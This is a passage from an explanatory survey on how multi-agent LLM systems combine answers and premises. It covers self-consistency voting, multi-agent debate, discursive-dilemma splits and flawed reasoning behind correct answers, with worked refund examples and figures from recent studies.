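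*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting premises, but a program does the weighing. Models extract the steps from 12 reasoning chains and merge equivalent ones. The program then weights each fact by the share of chains that state it. An answer's weight is the share of chains that reach it, multiplied by the average weight of the premises on its best-supported route.

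In the refund case, suppose the two findings lead directly to the decision. "Refund" has one chain in three and two premises that each have two-thirds support, so its weight is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. "No refund" has the other two chains, B and C. Each relies on one premise with two-thirds support and one with one-third, an average of 1/2, so the weight is 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.33. "No refund" still wins because the formula multiplies premise support by the answer's share of the vote. Premise support is more likely to change the result when the vote on the answer is close.

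In practice, Parulekar and colleagues' method rarely changed whether the answer was right. Over 4,857 cases, it corrected 110 of the majority vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones. Its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for the majority vote and 70.3% for a mixture-of-agents system. Parulekar and colleagues did not record how many of the changed answers involved a split.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an aggregator model follows the majority on the premises. An experiment could keep the answers fixed at four refusals and one refund, and vary only the reasons. If all four refusals say the item was used, the majority views on the premises support refusal. If two say it was used and two say it came back late, the majority views together imply a refund. An aggregator that counts only answers should refuse equally often in both versions, while one that counts premises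 should refuse in the first and grant the refund in the second.

A switch could also mean that the model treats the refusals as less reliable once their reasons differ. A third version, with three refusals because the item was used and one for lateness, would help to check this. The reasons would differ, but most proposals would still describe the item as used, so there would be no split. The experimenters would also have to withhold the customer's complaint from the aggregator, or it could decide the case itself.

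## Multi-agent debate: what discussion does to a split

In a *multi-agent debate*, the members read one another's reasoning and can change their minds before the system takes a vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard protocol in 2023. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use this version of it:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
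2. Each agent receives the question again, along with its own latest response and those of the others. The prompt asks it to use them "as additional advice" in revising its answer.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, and they may repeat the exchange for several rounds.
4. A program extracts the final answers and reports the most common one.

In some variants, each agent sees only some of the other agents' responses, or a central agent merges the responses after each round. Step 4 is the same vote as in self-consistency, except that the agents may have changed their answers during discussion.

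### How discussion could remove a split

Take the refund case again, with three agents instead of three proposers. A accepts both conditions, B thinks the item was used, and C thinks it came back late, so the verdict is a refusal and there is a split. Suppose the agents now talk until they all give the same answer.

| What happens in the debate | Returned in time? | Unused? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
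| B and C each accept what the other two say | yes (3 to 0) | yes (3 to 0) | yes (3 to 0) |
| A and C adopt B's view | yes (3 to 0) | no (3 to 0) | no (3 to 0) |
| A adopts B's view, C keeps its own | yes (2 to 1) | no (2 to 1) | no (3 to 0) |

Ideally, debate produces the outcome in the first row. B learns that both other agents think the item was unused, C learns that both others think it was on time, and all three agree on a refund. But the split also disappears in the other two rows, where the agents still refuse the refund and the majority view on whether the item was used changes to fit the refusal. Someone who reads only the final round would find no conflict in any of the three cases.

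With two conditions, a unanimous answer from consistent agents always means the split has gone, but with three the split can remain, as the pay-rise case showed. Such a group might never discuss its reasons. In most of the non-coding experiments in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a standard debate ended as soon as the agents agreed, and 24.3% of all debates ended after one round. If three agents refused a refund for three different reasons, the system would count them as agreeing and report the refusal before any of them had read the others' reasons.

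Discussion can also create a split. Suppose A and B accept both conditions and C rejects both, so the group grants the refund. C then persuades B that the item was used, while A persuades C that it was unused but not that it was returned on time. Each condition still has a two-to-one majority, but B now joins C in voting against the refund, so the majority opposes it.

### Why voting gets most of the credit

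Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a plain vote on the agents' first answers. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the plain vote. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The Qwen result depends heavily on one set of arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged almost the same with either method.

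The way a program extracts answers can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. On grade-school word problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% with the extraction method from earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

They explain these results with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent attaches a weight to every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, but the average comes out the same.) After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave it, itself included. If *w* is the weight on the correct answer, *W* the total weight, *N* the number of agents and *c* the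 number who answered correctly, then:

new belief in the correct answer = (*w* + *c*) / (*W* + *N*)

Suppose three identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, 1.8 of them will answer correctly, so the expected new belief in the correct answer is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3), which is again 60%. In a single debate, though, the belief rises to 75% if all three are right and falls to 37.5% if all three are wrong.

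A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that in their model, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, so debate does not change the agent's accuracy on average.

Before any discussion, voting raises accuracy from 60% for each agent to 64.8% for a majority of the three. After one round of debate, the vote in this example would be right 64.2% of the time. Accuracy falls slightly because all three agents have updated on the same first answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

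The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, including itself. This holds for identical agents who all hear one another, but it can fail when agents are connected in a line or ring and hear only their neighbours. Choi and colleagues show that when agents have different beliefs, the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale if all agents hear one another and have the same total weight. They did not study debates in which agents speak in turn.

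A more basic assumption is that every answer adds one unit of weight, however good the argument for it. A correct argument therefore has no extra influence in the model, even if it is more convincing, and only experiments can show whether real agents recognise good arguments. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents hardly changed on a test of everyday inference (79.0% to 78.7%), but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, so the martingale is at best an approximation there.

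The model also represents only answers, not premises, so it treats B's and C's refusals as the same. Choi and colleagues do not extend it to premises, but one can do so by attaching the weights to whole positions. If A's position (both conditions met), B's (used) and C's (late) start with equal weight, the updating rule treats them alike, so each is equally likely to end up with more than half the weight. Whenever one does, the split is gone, and in two cases out of three the group has settled on refusal. The rule ignores that A agrees with B about the date and with C about the item's condition, which agents would have to notice for discussion to work as hoped.

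Choi and colleagues tried to improve debate by steering it towards the majority answer. In one version, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it. In another, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. With two rounds of debate, both versions raised the Qwen average from 73.3% to about 76%, close to the result of a plain vote. In a split, however, both would preserve the majority verdict, because they follow the majority answer.

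### Agreement on the answer, differences in the reasons

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examines whether agents that agree on an answer also come to agree on the reasoning. In one example, three agents all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works.

Their main experiment used three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B and one round of debate, on 500 questions from MedQA (four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam) and 499 from MedThink-Bench (three to ten options). As a control, three agents voted without seeing each other's responses. The scoring works as follows:

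1. Keep only the agents who chose the majority answer, and skip the question if there are fewer than two.
2. Divide each response into steps.
3. Compare every step in one response with every step in the other. If a language model trained to detect contradictions gives a probability above 0.7, the pair scores −1. Otherwise it gets a similarity score based on the meaning of the two steps.
4. Match each step with its best-scoring counterpart, average the scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

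The *contradiction rate* is the share of best matches that score −1. Because the best match is the highest-scoring one, this formula can miss a contradiction when a step conflicts with the other response on one fact but resembles another part of it.

| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rate | 0.104 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.054 |
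| Similarity of steps | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Combined score | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.881 |
| Questions with no majority | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

Contradictions became much rarer, but the agents' reasoning became slightly less alike. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion". They suggest that agents remove the claims their peers dispute without replacing them with shared ones, and sometimes copy an answer without its reasoning. Accuracy hardly differed between the control and debate, at 83.8% and 84.2% on MedQA and 41.5% for both on MedThink-Bench.

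The fall in similarity is small. Compared with the control, the drop in the combined score on MedQA was within the margin of error. The drop was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and larger still in a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 of those questions. Three medically trained raters also judged 50 pairs of responses from ordinary and modified debates on a scale from 1 to 5. Even the lowest-scoring third of pairs on the automatic measure averaged 4.00 ("substantially aligned"). The prompt wording may also have contributed to the fall, since agents were asked only for an answer when revising and were not asked again to think step by step.

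The fall in contradictions is less certain, because the scoring leaves out every question without a majority. After debate, it left out 76 questions on MedQA and 71 on MedThink-Bench, which were probably harder than the rest. Wang and Yang therefore tried a worst case, in which every step on the excluded questions counted as a contradiction. The result then reversed on both benchmarks, with a contradiction rate after debate of 0.182 on MedQA, against 0.108 for the control, and 0.188 on MedThink-Bench, against 0.161.

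That assumption is extreme. The missing questions would need an average contradiction rate of about 0.52 on MedQA and 0.81 on MedThink-Bench for debate to match the control. Those rates are several times the rate Wang and Yang measured on any set. Debate probably reduced visible contradictions, but by less than the table suggests. Even in the worst case, the combined score stayed below the control's.

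An agent's commitment to its reasons can also weaken while its answer stays the same. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions, and agents ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, Qian measured how strongly two models endorsed their own earlier statements after a peer had pushed back. Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability of its chosen option barely moved. The other model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. Opinion questions have no correct answer to converge on, so answers may be less stable on factual ones. A vote on answers would not measure weakened commitment on either type of question.

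### Making agents name their grounds

Wang and Yang also tested a modified debate, the Grounded Debate Protocol, which changes only the prompts. An agent must write each step as a claim with a named ground, such as a medical fact or guideline. For example, an agent might claim that a patient has diabetes on the ground that two fasting glucose readings were above the diagnostic threshold. In the debate round, the agent must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends the other agents' claims, and it must give a ground for any disagreement. The prompt tells agents not to switch answers just because others disagree.

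Under this protocol, similarity rose during the debate from 0.835 to 0.912 on MedQA and from 0.836 to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench. Only 0.4% of questions in each set ended without a majority. Accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than in ordinary debate, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Part of the rise in similarity could come from the format. When Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance", the advantage over ordinary debate shrank by only 6% to 10%. But an agent that responds to a peer's claim has to repeat some of it, even to reject it, and repetition makes two texts look more alike. The measure doesn't reliably distinguish repetition from agreement, since pairs of agents that had chosen different answers still got combined scores between 0.83 and 0.95.

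Contradictions fell less than in ordinary debate, to 0.098 and 0.127. Wang and Yang attribute this to the format exposing conflicts that vague prose would hide. If so, the protocol is useful for finding splits, because counting votes on a premise requires knowing each agent's position on it.

It still does not count them. A contradiction between two agents is a different thing from a conflict between the verdict and the majority premises, and either can occur without the other:

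- **A contradiction without a split.** A accepts both conditions, B says the item came back in time but used, and C says it came back late and used. B and C contradict each other about the date, but the majority holds that the item was used, so the refusal follows.
- **A split without a contradiction.** Three of seven agents accept both conditions. Two refuse because the item was used and don't mention the date, and two refuse because it was late and don't mention use. Among the agents who address each condition, it wins by three to two, yet the refund loses by four to three. No two of the refusing agents contradict each other.

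Wang and Yang's measure also leaves out agents that gave a minority answer. In the seven-agent example, the three agents it leaves out cast every vote for the majority premises.

### What happens to a two-to-one majority

No study seems to have followed premise majorities through a debate, but two have followed answer majorities. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran three-round debates among three copies of each of three small models. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's.

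On questions with a reference answer, groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 76% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Gemma-4-E4B. For Qwen and Gemma, the share was about the same whether the group's final answer was right or wrong. These figures exclude groups that stayed divided, so they don't measure how often two-to-one majorities prevail overall.

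Debate also produced far more agreement. Groups that began two to one became unanimous between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often as in the control. Compared with a vote on the first answers, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 for Llama. Unanimous wrong answers became more common than in the control by 3.1 to 7.4 points. (Wang and Yang's debates, by contrast, left more questions without a majority. The prompts and models differed, and neither study explains the gap.)

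To measure how much independent judgment was left, Batra and colleagues calculated the effective number of voters, 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly. It equals 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the effective number was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, and between 1.70 and 2.10 in the control.

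Pitre and colleagues tracked majorities in debates with three, five or seven agents on six sets of questions. In 40.6% of all debates, the initial majority was wrong and stayed wrong. In another 20.7%, the initial majority was wrong but the final answer was correct, so about a third of wrong majorities ended in a correct answer. Right majorities were much more stable, with only about 9% ending in a wrong answer. Discussion therefore does more than preserve the initial majority view, although right majorities may also have been more common on easy questions.

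The recovery rate ranged from 11% on ethical judgments to 61% on medical questions. The medical figure is hard to interpret because the initial majority counted as wrong in 93% of those debates. Perhaps agents often gave no usable answer at first. Some agents could also look up evidence or use a calculator, so not every recovery came from discussion. Larger groups recovered about as often as small ones, but a correct minority lost in 17.7% of debates with seven agents, compared with 11.4% of those with three.

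### A split that exists before the debate

Suppose the agents in the refund case behave like the groups in Batra and colleagues' study. If they become unanimous, they will refuse the refund about three times in four. With two conditions and consistent agents, a unanimous refusal removes the split because at least one condition must have lost its majority. On this estimate, debate would usually remove the split by changing the majority view on a condition, and less often by changing the verdict.

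A split is an unusual two-to-one vote, though, because the two agents in the majority reach the same answer for conflicting reasons, which might weaken their influence. Batra and colleagues measured the effects of a peer's answer and a peer's reasoning on an agent separately, and in Qwen the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. A would read two refusals with conflicting reasons, while B would read two statements that the item was unused. Agents that weighed these reasons might reach a refund more often than we would expect from the general figures.

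Another of their results points the other way. They stopped agents that were about to change their answer, after the agents had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer at once. In Qwen, 65.4% of these forced answers already matched the answer the agent went on to give, compared with 22.3% of the changes in the control. The gap was smaller for Llama (52.4% against 35.4%). If A switches to refusal in this way, it may afterwards justify the refusal by writing that the item was used. The new majority on that premise would then partly result from the verdict and give it little independent support.

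For this reason, a check for splits has to start with the agents' first answers. If it records their rulings on each premise only after the debate, it will miss the cases in which agents changed those rulings to match the verdict.

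## Two conditions that resemble a split: differing reasons and inconsistent members

Even in the members' first answers, two other patterns are easy to mistake for a split. Members may agree on an answer but give different reasons, or a member may give an answer that doesn't follow from its stated premises. Either pattern can occur with or without a split, so anyone counting splits has to distinguish both from splits.

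### One answer, several reasons

Suppose a shop refunds any order that arrived faulty, was the wrong model or came late. One of these grounds is enough. Three members all grant the refund, and each mentions only the ground it relies on:

| | Faulty? | Wrong model? | Late? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | – | – | yes |
| Member 2 | – | yes | – | yes |
| Member 3 | – | – | yes | yes |

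No ground has majority support, so the system cannot give the customer a reason that most members stated. But a dash is not a "no". Member 1 hasn't said whether the shop sent the wrong model, so we can't yet tell whether the majority accepts or rejects that ground. If we asked all three members about every ground, they might answer like this:

| | Faulty? | Wrong model? | Late? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
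| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | no | yes |

This is harmless. Members 2 and 3 have no ground in common, but two of the three members think the shop sent the wrong model, and that is enough for a refund. The result changes if Member 1 rejects that ground too:

| | Faulty? | Wrong model? | Late? | Refund? |
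|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

Now a majority rejects each ground, yet all three members grant the refund. This is a true split under an "or" rule, and the reverse of the pay-rise case. The refusals in the earlier refund case have the same structure, because failing either condition is enough for a refusal.

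The members could have written the same explanations in the harmless case and in the split, so comparing the reasons they cite can't reveal a split unless they also say which other reasons they reject.

### Why low overlap need not mean conflict

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models the same 150 medical questions from MedQA and asked each model to choose an answer and list the clinical concepts behind it. The 15 pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time on average, but the overlap between their lists was only 0.088. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two, so two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B gave the same answer 94% of the time with an overlap of 0.09.

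Bolla and colleagues warn that two models that agree in this way do not necessarily corroborate each other. But their results also show that a low overlap proves little. They asked each model every question ten times, and the overlap among a single model's lists was only 0.03 to 0.14. The average across the six models was about 0.07, so a model's lists were no more similar to one another than to another model's lists. Each model may change its reasoning from run to run, but it seems more likely that the lists don't reliably reflect its reasoning.

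Overlap can be low simply because each model lists only some of the facts it accepts. If a case contains 20 relevant facts that both models accept, and each model lists five of them at random, the average overlap is about 0.15. Differences in wording can lower it further. In one of the study's examples, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited "congenital dysmorphic features" and "cardiac anomalies". If another model cited the same findings as "cleft palate" and "single overriding great vessel", the measured overlap would be zero unless the comparison matched related terms.

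To test whether the cited concepts mattered, Bolla and colleagues also deleted each one from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, which they take to suggest that many of the stated reasons are rationalisations. But under an "or" rule, we would expect the same result even from genuine reasons, because if two findings each establish the diagnosis, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged. The test is also noisy. Rewording a question without removing anything changed the answer about 22% of the time, averaged over the six models, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the deleted concept had mattered.

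To find a split, we would need to know whether one model rejects what another cites. Wang and Yang's contradiction rate comes closer to measuring this than overlap does, and it was only 10% to 14% before debate.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) avoided the wording problem by offering a fixed list of reasons. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short moral scenarios. The leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. For everyday wrongdoing, people and models could tick any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The average overlap between a person's choices and a model's was 0.350 on these scenarios and 0.235 on questions about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

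These numbers are less striking when compared with the overlap between two people, which was 0.420 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.265 for excuses. Machidon and colleagues point out that a harmful act may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust, so several principles can support the same judgment. An unticked principle is also ambiguous in the same way as a dash in the first table, because the annotator may reject the principle or may accept it but think another matters more.

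People and models still systematically emphasized different reasons. When asked to pick one main reason for their view of an excuse, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one scenario, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. These views are compatible, since stealing the car is wrong and also has no bearing on the toll. The difference isn't a split, but it may matter if someone relies on the models' explanations or applies their reasoning to new cases.

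Shared reasons don't guarantee a sound answer either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level questions that mathematicians write and grade, different models sometimes independently took the same unjustified shortcut, and their similar arguments could give a user a false sense of consensus.

### When an answer does not follow from its premises

The splits described so far involve members that apply the connection rule correctly, but real models sometimes don't. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and gets 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model has made two errors that cancel out. Suppose two of three samples do this.

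| | Rate used | Answer that follows | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.15 | 12 | 12 |
| Sample 2 | 0.2 | 16 | 12 |
| Sample 3 | 0.2 | 16 | 12 |
| Majority | 0.2 | 16 | 12 |

Most samples choose a rate of 0.2, which implies 16, but all the samples vote for 12. Consistent members could not have produced this conflict. A discursive dilemma needs at least two disputed premises, and here only the rate is disputed, since everyone agrees on the 80. If the members were consistent, a majority for 0.2 would also be a majority for 16.

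This is a split by definition, because the verdict conflicts with the majority premises, but the voting method didn't cause the conflict, so it is not a discursive dilemma. The remedy is to correct the samples' arithmetic, whereas in a discursive dilemma every member may have reasoned correctly.

The same thing can happen with yes/no conditions. The original refund rule, for example, requires the customer to have returned the item in time and not used it.

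| | Returned in time? | Unused? | Refund that follows | Refund given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no | yes |

If a majority grants the refund while a majority holds that the item was used, at least one member must have broken the rule.

A slip can also hide a discursive dilemma. In the original refund case, A accepts both conditions, B thinks the item was used, and C thinks it came back late. If C nevertheless writes "refund", the refund wins by two votes to one and matches the majority premises. Comparing the verdict with those premises would reveal no problem, although consistent votes would have produced a two-to-one refusal.

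We can separate the two effects by working out the answer that follows from each member's premises and then taking a majority vote over those answers.

| | Majority premises imply | Majority of the answers that follow | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refund case | refund | no refund | no refund | discursive dilemma |
| B's slip, in the table above | no refund | no refund | refund | inconsistent member |
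| C's slip | refund | no refund | refund | both, cancelling out |

A discursive dilemma occurs when the first two columns differ. When the second and third differ, inconsistent members have changed the result. The check works only if every member states a view on each premise and accepts the same rule. If B accepts a different rule, under which trying an item on once doesn't matter, its decision follows from that rule and may not be a mistake.

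### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Studies of right answers reached by bad reasoning give indirect evidence of how common inconsistent members are, because the studies count many kinds of flaw. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained by rewarding correct final answers, and sorted the flaws into six types.

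Some of these types involve a false or unproven premise but no inconsistency. In one of their examples, a model calculates *x* = −5 when the true value is 5. The question asks only for the absolute value, so the correct answer, 5, still follows from the false premise. In another, a model assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case.

The clearest example of an answer that doesn't follow is what Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step", where the model suddenly writes the correct result after some confused working, with no derivation. Miracle steps made up 21 of the 131 flaws they counted. To find out where such answers come from, they made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws.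 Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers during training, although the link is only a correlation. If they are right, the premises in these solutions may have had little to do with the answer, and we would learn little from a vote on those premises about why the group reached its verdict.

Giving a model the correct answer doesn't reliably help it judge reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four recent smaller models found the faulty steps in solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Supplying the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

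Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer by unsound reasoning on 4 of 29 questions (apparently those it answered correctly), Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 of 26 and o4-mini on 12 of 25. Stronger models can therefore fail in the same way, but because the questions were selected for this failure, the figures don't measure how often it happens on ordinary questions.

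Training can make these failures less common. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the small model for the quality of its whole solution instead of just its final answer, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

Advani reports how often correct answers to ordinary questions had flawed reasoning, but only for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three other language models scored each step of a solution as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). The average is the solution's *Reasoning Integrity Score*, and Advani called a solution flawed if it scored below 0.8. On this measure, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

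These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. One wrong step in four gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one in five gives 0.80, which doesn't. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer follows from the steps. A solution that reasons correctly from a false premise can fail, while one with sound steps and a mismatched final answer can pass. Advani sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Among those from solutions written without extra prompting, only 14.3% were invalid inferences. Most of the rest were calculation errors, which include using the wrong numbers as well as arithmetic mistakes.

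Looking only at correct answers also misses cases where the reasoning is right but the answer is wrong. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that derives the right result and then copies the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. An ensemble member that did this would vote correctly on every premise but wrongly on the conclusion.

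### How far newer models differ

Newer models do better, but researchers have measured them in different ways. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), earlier work found a gap of about 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and some of it found that the gap grew with model size. In the newer tests, the gap shrank for the best and largest models.

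*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,920 solutions by the model nemotron-3-super to problems from AIME 2026, of which 1,536 had the right answer. A jury of four other language models found at least one real defect in 505 of the correct solutions, or 33%. The jury called few of the defects in correct solutions fatal, an average of 0.17 out of 0.99 per solution, compared with 2.31 out of 4.86 in wrong solutions.

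The figure of a third is not comparable with Advani's 50% to 69%, because the jury counts even one wrong step as a defect. The AIME solutions averaged 154 steps, and a solution of that length with one wrong step would still score above 0.99 on Advani's scale. The jury also makes mistakes. On a benchmark with human labels, about a fifth of the steps that a similar jury flagged were not errors.

Wang, Singh and colleagues then described the defects to the model and asked it to solve the problems again from scratch. It got 487 of the 505 right a second time. The prompt included the original solution, which may have helped, but the result suggests that few of these answers had depended on the flawed steps.

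Stricter standards produce much larger gaps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 6.0% when every step had to be sound as well as the final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges found that only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a valid proof, although two other models with similar answer accuracy did noticeably better. On the research-level questions in *IMProofBench*, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and gave complete solutions to an estimated 49% of questions. (The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the difference is only a rough guide.)

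However, a model that skips a difficult step in a proof may still hold premises that fully support its answer, so an incomplete proof is not necessarily inconsistent. These figures therefore do not measure how often a model's answer conflicts with its own premises, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. A more direct test would compare a model's rulings on separate criteria with its overall decision.

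### A single model as a group of writers

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest why a single model might be inconsistent. A language model learns from texts by many people. If its confidence in each sentence reflects the share of writers who assert it, that confidence is in effect the result of a separate vote on that sentence. The model's beliefs could then conflict even if every writer was consistent.

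Suppose three writers rank three tennis players from tallest to shortest as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two writers think player 1 is taller than player 2, two think player 2 is taller than player 3, and two think player 3 is taller than player 1. Each writer's ranking is consistent, but a model that adopted all three majority views would be inconsistent, because they can't all be true.

Betz and Richardson tested the idea in an artificial language that can express only that one item ranks above or below another. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, gave each author a consistent ranking, and trained a small model from scratch on about 100,000 texts from each group. Where most authors had expressed a view, the model's confidence in a sentence was close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models violated the ordering rule in up to one in five of the cases tested, and models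 tended to violate it more often when the majority views of their authors did too (the correlation was 0.54).

Betz and Richardson know of no other explanation for this correlation. But it accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so voting is unlikely to be the only cause. They also caution that the language is extremely simple, and offer the result as a hypothesis about models trained on ordinary text. Some real inconsistencies don't seem to fit this hypothesis well. They report that an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Writers rarely disagree about such facts, so a vote among writers seems an unlikely cause.

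The models became more consistent after they wrote out what followed from their own beliefs and were trained on the resulting texts. In one set of groups, violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Writing out a chain of reasoning might have a similar effect without training, because the model can draw its conclusion from premises it has just written down. If so, asking about each premise and the conclusion in separate prompts may reveal conflicts that would not appear within a single response. To check whether a member's actual vote is consistent with its premises, a researcher should take both from the same response.

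## How likely splits are in theory

List built a probability model to calculate how often groups of consistent members should split. The model has two premises under an "and" rule and an odd number of members, so that votes never tie. Each member accepts both premises (with probability α), only the first (β), only the second (γ) or neither (δ).

List assumes that these probabilities are the same for every member and that members judge independently. Repeated samples fit both assumptions on any single question, since they come from the same model and prompt and cannot influence one another. Panels of different models usually don't, and neither do agents that have debated.

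### Three members

A group of three splits only if its members hold the same positions as the three judges: one accepts both premises, one only the first and one only the second. The probability that Judges 1, 2 and 3 take these positions in that order is αβγ. Three people can share out three positions in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so:

probability of a split = 6αβγ

If all four positions are equally likely, the probability of a split is 6 × (1/4)³, or 9.4%. It is highest, at 22.2%, when α, β and γ are each one third. If the probabilities of the positions are unknown, one could treat every combination of them as equally likely. The 20 possible tallies of three members then have the same chance, and only one is a split, so the average probability of a split is 5%.

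These figures assume that every member rules on every premise. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2014) lets members stay undecided. Two yes/no questions allow four possible states of the world, and each member keeps at least one of these open. Members then revise their views by majority, state by state, and become inconsistent if they rule out all four. With three members who listen only to others with fairly similar views, this happens in 24 of 3,375 equally likely cases, or 0.7%. The probability stays below 2% throughout the model and shrinks as groups grow. Undecided members make it harder for a majority to rule out all four states. An LLM that must answer yes or no on each condition is closer to List's case.

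### Larger groups

For a group of *n* members, the probability that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* of them hold the four positions is:

*n*! / (*a*! *b*! *c*! *d*!) × αᵃ βᵇ γᶜ δᵈ

Adding this up over all the tallies that meet the condition for a split gives the total probability. List calculated it for several sets of probabilities and group sizes, including these:

| α, β, γ, δ (%) | 3 members | 11 | 31 | 101 | 501 | 1,501 |
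|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26, 25, 25, 24 | 10% | 24% | 29% | 34% | 45% | 61% |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 22% | 62% | 91% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 49, 20, 20, 11 | 12% | 36% | 52% | 58% | 67% | 78% |
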